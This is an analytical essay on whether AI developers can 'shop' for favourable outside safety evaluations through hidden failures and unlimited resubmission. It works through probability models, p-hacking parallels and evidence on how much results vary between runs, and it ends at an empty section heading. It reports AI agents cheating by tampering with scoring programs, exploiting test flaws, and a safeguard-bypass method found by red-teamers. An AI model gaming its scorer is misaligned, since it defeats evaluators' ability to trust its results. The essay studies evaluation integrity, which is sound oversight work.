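# Can AI developers shop for evaluations when rejections are confidential and reapplication is unlimited?

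## What shopping for an evaluation means

Evaluation shopping means putting an AI model through outside tests until it passes one, then relying on that pass even though the model has not improved in what the test should measure. The term follows "opinion shopping" in financial auditing, where a company looks for an auditor who will give the opinion it wants. The practice matters for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because developers increasingly use outside results to show governments and others that a model is safe enough to release, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) observes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) asks for standard contract terms that would stop companies from "shopping for favorable auditors".

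### How outside evaluation works

An evaluator tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private. Anthropic works with SecureBio, the non-profit METR and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Several US bills would add independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the government to check AI developers.

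According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators until recently often received the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Many can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Evaluators also have little time. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

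The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a wide range of tests. They examine whether a model can help with chemical, biological or cyber misuse, how it affects people and society, whether it can act without close supervision, and whether its safeguards are weak. Automated question sets, graded by another AI model, are the broadest tests. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, human experts try to draw harmful help out of the model. In uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

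The developer usually sets the standard its model must meet. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by an industry body of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer's own team first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could substantially help someone cause severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may check either stage, and they can disagree with the developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

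An evaluator can therefore pass a model because they did not find something. A false pass is given to a model that does not meet the standard, and a false fail to one that does. In a test for dangerous abilities, a hurried evaluator who overlooks an ability gives a false pass, which Charnock and colleagues call a false negative.

Developers also choose their evaluators and decide when and how deeply to involve them. Brundage and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Even METR, which is funded by donations, has received access to companies' models and free use of them. OpenAI pays its assessors in money or subsidised computing and does not tie the payment to the result, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing site that summarised the company's policy.

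The contract determines what happens to the result. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically work under custom, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. The public may get a paragraph in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", and the evaluators' names were withheld in another answer.

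This began to change in autumn 2026. In September, frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic gave a METR team such access and kept no veto over what METR publishes, only a right to redact within narrow categories. OpenAI started a pilot in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four participants: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access looked much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

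"Pass" and "fail" are simplifications. Most results are pages of findings, which become a pass when a developer, customer or regulator treats them as good enough to go ahead. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly complains that, on the risk of losing control of AI, companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

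### Four responses to a failure

Here, an attempt is one submission of one version of a model to one evaluator, ending in a result. A confidential rejection is a failed attempt that the developer does not disclose. It matters whether the developer keeps it from the public, other evaluators or the regulator. A reapplication is any further attempt after a failure, with the same model or a changed one.

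The developer can ask for the same test again. Since the model is the same, a pass on the second try must come from chance or from a difference in how the test was run. The request may be honest, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often turns up errors in the original testing, and a rerun may correct a false fail. But a developer has little reason to rerun a test its model passed, and if it repeats only the tests its model failed, the reruns can correct false fails but not false passes.

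A developer can take its model to another evaluator. A second opinion is reasonable when the first evaluator lacked the right expertise or misread the evidence. But switching evaluators is also the obvious way to get an easier test, because evaluators design their studies differently and, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. If two evaluators disagree, publishing both reports is useful to the public, while publishing only the favourable one hides the disagreement.

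The developer can submit a slightly different version, with new standing instructions, a little more training, or a stricter filter on some words. When it uses feedback from earlier attempts to choose what to submit next, it is conducting an adaptive search. The feedback may lead it to a safer model, or only to one that passes this test without being safer.

A developer can instead repair the fault by finding out why the model failed, fixing the cause and submitting the repaired model. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK institute and CAISI have both found safety problems before release that developers then addressed. This is a large part of what testing is for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors allow time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is a good way to allow for repairs,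 provided the original finding is still published afterwards.

Only repair is plainly not shopping, because the new result comes from a real improvement in what the test should measure. After a rerun, a change of evaluator or a small tweak, the model could pass while being exactly as dangerous as before. Not every such attempt is dishonest, but a pass alone does not show that the model has become safer.

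The line between repairing a model and shopping for a pass can also be unclear. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model will explain a step in making a nerve agent if the request comes as dialogue for a novel. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and resubmits it, and it passes. The developer has repaired the model if it now also refuses when someone poses as a safety inspector or splits the question into harmless-looking parts, but has only found a version that passes if the model learned to refuse just fictional dialogue. Both versions would give the same answers on the original test, so an evaluator would need new prompts to tell them apart. The developer may sincerely believe it has repaired the model, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, adversarial testing shows that training a model to behave often makes only shallow changes and leaves the harmful abilities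 within reach.

### The argument in four premises

The case that shopping can make a pass misleading runs as follows.

1. The same model can pass one attempt and fail another for reasons unrelated to its safety.
2. The developer can keep trying at a cost below the value of a pass.
3. Failed attempts do not count against later ones, because those who judge or rely on the later ones never see them.
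4. Those who rely on a pass cannot correct for the missing failures.

Therefore a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it appears to be.

The argument depends on all four conditions. If results never varied, a rerun would only repeat the failure. If attempts were expensive, few developers would make many. An evaluator who saw the earlier failures could take them into account, and a customer who knew how many failures were missing could give the pass less weight. The developer doesn't have to be dishonest, because a team that believes in its model, blames each failure on a bad test and stops at the first success will produce the same misleading record. The conclusion is only about the evidence, since a model that passes on its third attempt may be safe and its two failures may have been false fails.

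The easiest premise to accept is that results vary between attempts. Frontier models do not give the same answer every time, and the Frontier Model Forum says that results can also shift with small changes in a prompt's wording, with settings such as temperature (how random the answers are) and with the scoring method. Each further attempt therefore gives an unsafe model another chance of a false pass. The size of that chance depends on how much results vary in practice and how far the model is from the threshold.

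It is less clear that developers can repeat evaluations quickly and cheaply. In the AI Security Institute's scheme, light automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual work take one to two weeks, and the deepest ones take several weeks. For a developer with a release date, the delay may hurt more than any fee. Repeating an automated test adds little delay, but embedded assessments take much longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and the smaller project in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks. The value of a pass also varies. While outside testing remains voluntary, a developer that fails can release the model without a pass, and may find that easier than shopping for one. Developers have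 more reason to shop when a customer or a law requires a pass.

There is direct evidence that a developer could have kept an outside assessment secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of AI agents inside those companies. METR let participants leave silently at any point before they had approved the use of their non-public information, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth company began and withdrew. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to the company for approval. METR disclosed these terms itself, and said it offered the silent exit partly because it needs good working relationships with companies. The terms allowed a company to hide a failure, though this is not evidence that any company did.

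Unfavourable verdicts do reach the public, however. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Even partial disclosure is very different from a hidden failure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions.

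People who rely on the pass could correct for hidden failures if they knew how many attempts the developer had made, or if they could repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access to the same model lets outsiders replicate results and keeps developers from picking out their best runs. But a hospital or bank buying an AI service can hardly rerun a bioweapons test, and if the system card omits the evaluator's name, it can't ask the evaluator either. The buyer might still distrust any developer that doesn't disclose its record, though how well this works is a separate question.

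### Secrecy and unlimited attempts

Confidential rejection and unlimited reapplication can each exist without the other, though concerns about shopping often combine them. In the table, "hidden" means hidden from whoever relies on the pass.

| | Attempts limited | Attempts unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures disclosed** | The developer gets a few tries, and everyone sees how each one ended. Little room for shopping remains. | The developer can try as often as it likes, and can repair the model in stages. Readers can count the failures and discount the pass. |
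| **Failures hidden** | The developer can bury a few failures. The pass looks better than it should, but a reader who knows the limit can work out the worst case. | The developer can try until a pass comes and show only that. Readers cannot tell a pass on the first try from one on the twentieth. |

Disclosing rejections without limiting reapplication suits developers who honestly fix problems, because both the failure and the improvement stay on the record. METR came close to this with the Anthropic review, publishing the original and an updated version, each with an appendix on how the two differ. The system that Brundage and colleagues describe is nearer the bottom right, because it is voluntary and uses confidential contracts. A purely voluntary system has no one to cap the number of reapplications.

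A failure can also belong in both rows. If the developer shows it to the next evaluator but not to the public, the evaluator can take it into account, but the public has to trust that the evaluator did.

Confidential rejections and unlimited reapplication are separate conditions, but confidentiality can undermine a limit on reapplication by preventing evaluators from counting attempts made elsewhere. Suppose each of five evaluators allows two attempts per model and none can see the others' records. The developer then has ten attempts, even though every evaluator enforces its limit. A register shared among evaluators but closed to the public would be enough to keep the total at two.

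## How repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass

Ten attempts give an unsafe model a far better chance of a false pass than two do, and simple probability shows by how much. Suppose an unsafe model has the same chance, a, of passing each attempt, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The model fails any one attempt with probability 1 − a, and fails n attempts in a row with probability (1 − a)^n. In every other case it passes at least once, so the chance of at least one false pass is:

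1 − (1 − a)^n

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 22.6% over five attempts, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. With no limit on attempts, it approaches 100%.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, applies the formula to an AI system that goes through the same audit each time it returns to service. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 returns, with a 400-task audit each time and a rule that the system must fail fewer than 5% of its tasks. On each return there was a 30% chance that the system broke the rule. When the rule-breaking systems failed exactly 5% of tasks, the audits wrongly certified at least one of them in 23.1% of sequences. When they failed 8% of tasks, this happened in only 0.02% of sequences. No real AI system took part, but the simulation shows that a depends heavily on the model. Resubmitting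 a narrowly unsafe model may well pay off, while a grossly unsafe one almost never gets through.

The 5% figure is a convention borrowed from science, and a safety test can have a much higher chance of a false pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand. Such a model would give no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 test prompts, 73.1% of the time. If a developer tried two sets of that size with different prompts, the chance of at least one clean result would be about 93%. A single test would need about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%, and none of the eight public sets in the paper has that many.

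Whether a developer keeps trying depends on what an attempt costs and what a pass is worth. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug is a placebo. A trial costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of a false pass. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and does. When attempts are independent, the same calculation applies after every failure, so a company that finds one trial worthwhile has no reason to stop until it passes. On average, it would need twenty trials costing $200 million in total, for a net gain of $800 million.

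### What a pass tells the reader

Someone relying on a pass needs to know how likely a passing model is to be unsafe. Bayes' rule lets us calculate this by comparing how many unsafe and safe models pass. Suppose that half of all submitted models are unsafe, and that unsafe models pass 5% of attempts while safe ones pass 90%. If 1,000 models each make one attempt, 25 unsafe and 450 safe ones pass. The probability that a passing model is unsafe is therefore 25/475, or 5.3%, down from 50% before the test.

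Now suppose that developers can hide their failures, and that each keeps trying until its model passes or it runs out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 99% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | almost 100% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | almost 100% | 28.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | almost 100% | 39.1% |
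| No limit | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With up to ten attempts, the risk is about 29%. With no limit, every model eventually passes and the risk is back at 50%, so a pass gives no information about the risk.

A reader who could see the failures would learn much more. A model that passed on its first attempt has a 5.3% chance of being unsafe. If it passed on its third, the chance is 83%, because a safe model fails twice in a row only 1% of the time.

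A reader can also miss failures that nobody has hidden. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) applied the same algebra to scientific claims that several teams test separately. In his example, researchers search 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. A significant result from a single team makes a variant about 12 times as likely to be one of the ten. If ten teams run the study and at least one gets a significant result, his formula gives a factor of only about 2.5 (the essay prints 1.5). A reader who hears only about the success will overrate it, even if each team ran one honest test.

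Easy retries may also change which models developers submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) argues that when a regulator accepts weaker evidence, companies run more trials of less promising drugs. If developers responded to unlimited retries in the same way, the share of unsafe models among those submitted might rise from 50% to, say, 70%. A pass that gave no information about safety would then leave a 70% chance that the model is unsafe.

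### When retries add nothing

These figures all assume independent attempts, which is often unrealistic when the model stays the same. In the extreme case, 5% of unsafe models always pass the test and the other 95% never do, so the false-pass rate is 5% whether developers get one attempt or a thousand. Retries would then make a pass slightly stronger evidence of safety, provided that safe models still fail only by bad luck. After ten attempts nearly all the safe models would have passed, so the probability that a passing model is unsafe would fall from 5.3% to 4.8%.

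To cover such cases, let p be the chance that a particular unsafe model passes an attempt, and let p vary between models. The chance that an unsafe model picked at random passes at least once in n attempts is then:

1 − E[(1 − p)^n]

Here E means the average over all unsafe models. If p is the same for every model, the formula reduces to the earlier one. If p is always either 0 or 1, the number of attempts makes no difference. Most real cases presumably lie in between. Suppose half of the unsafe models have a 10% chance of passing each attempt and the other half never pass. The average chance is still 5%, but after twenty attempts 43.9% of unsafe models have passed, compared with 64.2% if every model had a 5% chance, and the figure can never exceed 50%.

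For a given average chance of passing, variation between models can only make shopping less effective, because failures often have a lasting cause. A model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent will keep failing for as long as it does so. Models on their second attempt are therefore less likely to pass, on average, than models on their first. A lasting cause can also produce passes. If none of the test's prompts touches on a model's fault, the model passes every time, including the first, so its developer has no need to shop.

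Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate a similar average for a developer that privately scores several related models and submits the best. They split each model's lead over a rival into a part that all the related models share and a part specific to that model. For each value of the shared part, they calculate the chance that at least one model comes out ahead by luck, then average over those values. Identical models would require no correction, but in their examples 27 related models required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

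Yang and Chen also warn against judging a group of models by its average correlation, because one odd model among many near-copies gives the developer another real chance of passing. Likewise, nine evaluators with similar prompts may all catch the same fault, so trying all nine is hardly better than trying one. But a tenth whose prompts don't test for the fault will pass the model. A developer can also use feedback from its failures to raise the chance of passing, which neither formula accounts for. How close real evaluations come to independent attempts depends on how much one model's results vary from run to run.

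### The case for allowing a retry

Forbidding retries also blocks safe models that fail their only attempt. In the example, safe models fail 10% of attempts, and allowing one retry cuts their failure rate to 1%. But it also raises the false-pass rate for unsafe models from 5% to 9.75%. Out of 1,000 models, half of them unsafe, one retry lets 45 more safe models and about 24 more unsafe ones pass. A second retry adds only four or five safe models and another 23 unsafe ones.

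On these figures, the first retry is worth allowing if releasing an unsafe model is less than about 1.9 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That may be true of a model with a minor fault, but hardly of one that could help someone make a biological weapon. The retry is easier to justify if unsafe models usually fail for reasons that persist from one attempt to the next, because fewer of them would then pass on the second try.

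The chance of a false pass also depends on which failures can be retried. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* (Reinagel, 2023) simulated laboratories that started with eight observations per group and tested for an effect that did not exist. When they kept adding data until they had a significant result or 1,000 observations, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 43%. When they added data only after a near miss, and stopped at 32 observations, it rose only to 6.25%. This rule also raised the chance of detecting a large real effect from 46% to 58%. Limiting retries to near misses might work for AI models too, but less well, because the models that narrowly fail will include many that really are just below the standard.

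Factories sometimes plan for retries. *Innovative Quality Determination by Integrating Process Incapability Index into Variable Sampling Plan* (Darmawan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes inspections in which a supplier may resubmit a rejected batch a fixed number of times. It assumes that the batch has not improved, and sets the pass mark so that the total risks of passing a bad batch and of rejecting a good one stay within agreed limits. In one example, allowing three inspections instead of two cuts the sample for each inspection from 80 items to 68 but requires a stricter pass mark. The scheme only works if the inspector knows how many times the supplier has already submitted the batch.

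Medical examiners have debated whether to cap the number of attempts. Since 1999, doctors have been able to take the British exam for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians as often as they like, and one candidate took its first part 26 times. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* (McManus and Ludka, 2012) analysed 70,856 attempts at that part. On average, candidates' actual ability was still improving at their tenth attempt, although some seemed to have a ceiling below the pass mark and were very unlikely ever to pass. McManus and Ludka reject a fixed cap because luck already helps candidates on their second attempt, rather than starting to matter at a later one such as the seventh. They also reject unlimited attempts, because luck matters more as attempts accumulate.

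### P-hacking

In science, the same kind of search is called p-hacking, which means trying several analyses of the data and reporting one that gives a statistically significant result. By convention, a result is significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A single planned analysis therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, the counterpart of a false pass, when there is no real effect.

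In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated what happens when researchers can choose among several analyses. They generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one analysis gave a significant result.

| What the researcher can choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one planned analysis | 5% |
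| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after seeing the result | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to leave out one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each choice is easy to defend, and Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity and wishful thinking more than dishonesty. They used a real experiment to show how convincing a false result can look. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard another song. The short account of the experiment was truthful, but it left out a third song, many other questions to the students, and the fact that the researchers had checked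 for significance after about every ten participants. It also omitted that the effect wasn't significant without an adjustment for the age of the students' fathers. A later paper, *Big little lies*, collects and simulates a non-exhaustive list of twelve p-hacking strategies.

Optional stopping means checking the results as they come in and stopping at the first significant one. In another simulation, Simmons and colleagues started with 10 observations per group and tested again after each further observation per group, up to 50. This produced false positives 22.1% of the time. The procedure allows up to 41 tests, and if they were independent, the rate would have been about 88%. It was lower because each test uses nearly the same data as the one before. In theory, a regulator can guard against optional stopping. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh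 and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to tie rewards to evidence so that the maker of a bad product cannot expect a profit, no matter when it stops testing.

AI evaluations leave at least as much room for choice as psychology experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists six choices, which are the prompt, model, sampling settings, number of retries, method of reading the answers and measure of success. With three options for each, there are 729 ways to run one experiment. Someone who picks the settings after seeing the results can therefore search for a favorable one within a single attempt. Scientists try to prevent p-hacking by preregistering, or publishing their plan before they collect the data. But *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run a released model at any time and revise the analysis immediately,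 so the plan may not really come first. A developer has the same freedom with its own model before it submits anything.

Repeated evaluation differs from p-hacking in other ways too. A developer can make its model safer between attempts, so a pass after several failures may be deserved, whereas a psychologist can't change whether a song makes people younger. P-hacking also takes little effort, because researchers reanalyse data they already have. An outside evaluation takes days or weeks, and the evaluator can refuse to repeat it.

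Unlike a p-hacker, who needs a positive finding, a developer often needs the evaluator to find nothing. Optional stopping therefore helps the developer when testing ends before the first harmful answer appears. Evaluators can prevent this by requiring the model to demonstrate a low failure rate, as in deVadoss's audits. With a 5% limit on failures and a 5% false-pass rate, a model would need at least 59 tasks to pass such an audit, even if it got every one right.

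Psychologists also know the error rate of a single test, because they set the threshold for significance. An evaluator who looks for dangerous abilities and reports finding none doesn't know how often the test misses them, and would have to estimate that by running it on models known to be unsafe.

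## How much results vary for the same AI model

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the first premise, that the same model can pass one attempt and fail another. But results vary for four reasons, and a developer can exploit only some of them by reapplying to the same evaluator.

| Source of variation | What differs between attempts | Can the developer exploit it by retrying with the same evaluator? |
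|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model's answers to the same prompts | Yes |
| Test items | The prompts or tasks | Only if the evaluator uses new items each time |
| Set-up | The tools, instructions, time and computing allowed | Only if the evaluator agrees to change them |
| Judgement | What counts as a failure | Hardly ever |

A developer that changes evaluator may get a difference in all four at once.

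### Chance

Much of the evidence on how scores vary by chance comes from coding tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs by AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The same model's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the least random setting. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agents then followed different strategies.

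Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A model whose true average is 1.5 points below the passing score has a 16% chance of passing one attempt and a 58% chance of passing at least one of five. If its average is 4.5 points below the passing score, its chance of passing at least one of five is less than 1%.

Evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging over several runs. An evaluator needs about nine runs of a coding test to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain, according to an estimate cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). That paper uses approximations from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which set out the statistics for language models.

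A model's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range coding model five times, and the overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web development tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature zero. Retrying therefore helps a developer most when the standard depends on a few tasks, such as completing a particular cyberattack.

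The same problem affects even very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each prompt. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But their average fell to 86% when a family counted as correct only if the model got all four variants right on four tries each. These figures overstate how often models fail everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong.

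Many safety standards are the stricter kind, because a model that refuses to help with a nerve agent 97% of the time is not safe. An evaluator who asks only once will often see just a refusal.

Only some of these errors come from chance. Kelly and colleagues attribute, on average, about half of a model's shortfall to prompts it got wrong on all six tries, and the other half to prompts it got wrong only sometimes. Retrying can hide only the second kind of error. Four tries at each prompt instead of one would raise the chance of at least one right answer from 97.8% to only 97.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, but from 68.7% to 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast between two models on an expense reimbursement task. Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Doubao scored 0.10 on all three of its runs.

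### Test items and set-up

When an AI company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" (Anthropic, *Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026). Someone else might have built a different set. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models they tested failed the same variant in a family of four spatial reasoning prompts. The models got that variant wrong on 78 of 108 tries, but got the other three wrong on only 11 of 324. An evaluator would therefore report a serious weakness only if they happened to use the difficult variant.

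A developer could exploit this difference if the evaluator drew new prompts for each attempt, but not by repeating a fixed test, which would still contain the difficult prompt. New prompts make it harder to train a model on the test, but they also give the same model another chance to avoid its weak spot. An evaluator can get the benefit without this drawback by adding new prompts and keeping the ones the model failed.

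The test set-up can matter even more than the prompts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A small budget therefore favours a developer that wants the evaluator to find no dangerous ability. The institute also used a coding agent to build custom software for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its experts found one method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator who only typed prompts by hand might have judged the safeguards adequate.

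More thinking changes some models' results much more than others'. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers in a family right 35.3% of the time when set to think briefly and 67.6% of the time at its maximum setting. For Gemini 4 Neon, the setting made almost no difference. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether the setting will matter for a given model, so it can't assume that a result from one setting will hold at another.

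Access also affects what an evaluator can find. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to carry out three auditing tasks with different resources. Access to a model's internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real response or one it gave to a different input. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, the number of queries and computing power mattered more than access. A developer that offers little access may therefore get a milder report on some questions without changing evaluator. If it offers two evaluators different access, their reports may differ even though both were careful.

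Testers' skill also varies. In one set of public red-teaming figures on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site run by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke through any model's safeguards. Some participants probably tried much harder than others, but a developer that hired one at random would most likely have received a clean report.

### What counts as a failure

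Two evaluators can also review the same model behaviour and disagree about whether the model failed. Direct comparisons of two organisations testing one frontier model are scarce, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) comes close by applying different scoring methods to the same 2,160 recorded runs. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of them. When the AI judge scored the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. A developer would therefore change far more verdicts by switching between these methods than by having the same judge score the runs again.

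Government evaluators also define cheating differently. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no explicit rule, according to NIST, its parent agency. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions as cheating if they go outside a task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit them. If an agent found an unforeseen shortcut that was within scope and broke no rule, CAISI would count it as cheating, but UK AISI would not.

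Scoring decisions can change a headline result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests, as OpenAI reports. If a regulator had set a threshold of 10 hours, the same runs would have put the model above or below it depending on whether those successes counted.

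Evaluators disagree most where the standard is vague. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI judges assessed whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One answer listed the scientific topics a student should study but left out evolution and climate change. One judge thought the omission sacrificed factual accuracy, while another reached the opposite verdict. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that human experts also disagreed when they rated answers about mental health, and that the amount of disagreement depended on the model. Some developers would therefore gain more than others from a second opinion.

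Evaluators agree much more when the question is straightforward. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used three AI judges to assess whether an answer fulfilled a harmful request, and found consistently high agreement among them. A developer therefore has less to gain from changing evaluator when the test is for whether a model gave usable instructions for a weapon than when it is for whether a model is likely to escape human control. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring the latter.

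### A worked example: rare cheating

Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It runs each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the model cheats. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

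If an evaluator passes any model that doesn't cheat in any of 25 independent runs, a model that cheats 4.1% of the time passes with probability 0.959^25, or 35%. If its developer can submit it three times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.65^3, or 73%. The table applies the same calculation to some of the other models Gray Swan tested.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance that one test is clean | Chance that at least one of three is clean |
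|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 82% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 12% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 2% | 7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | about 1 in 50 million | about 1 in 18 million |

Whether a clean result is a false pass depends on the standard. If the standard allowed cheating in up to 1% of runs, Astra would meet it and Fable would not. A single test would distinguish them fairly well, but if each were tested three times, both would probably get at least one clean result.

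Longer tests make it less likely that a model that cheats will get a clean result by chance. A model that cheats in 4.1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of a clean result on a 72-run test. Three hidden attempts at that test would raise the chance of at least one clean result to 14%, and the evaluator would need 98 runs per test to bring it back below 5%.

The measured rates are uncertain. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A 25-run test has a 74% chance of being clean if the true rate is 1.2%, but a 13% chance if it is 7.8%.

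These figures also assume independent runs. If a test runs the same 25 scenarios once each and the model cheats at an average rate of 4.1%, the chance of a clean result is at most 35%. The chance is lower if the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios, and zero if the model always cheats in one of them.

### Differences that retries could not hide

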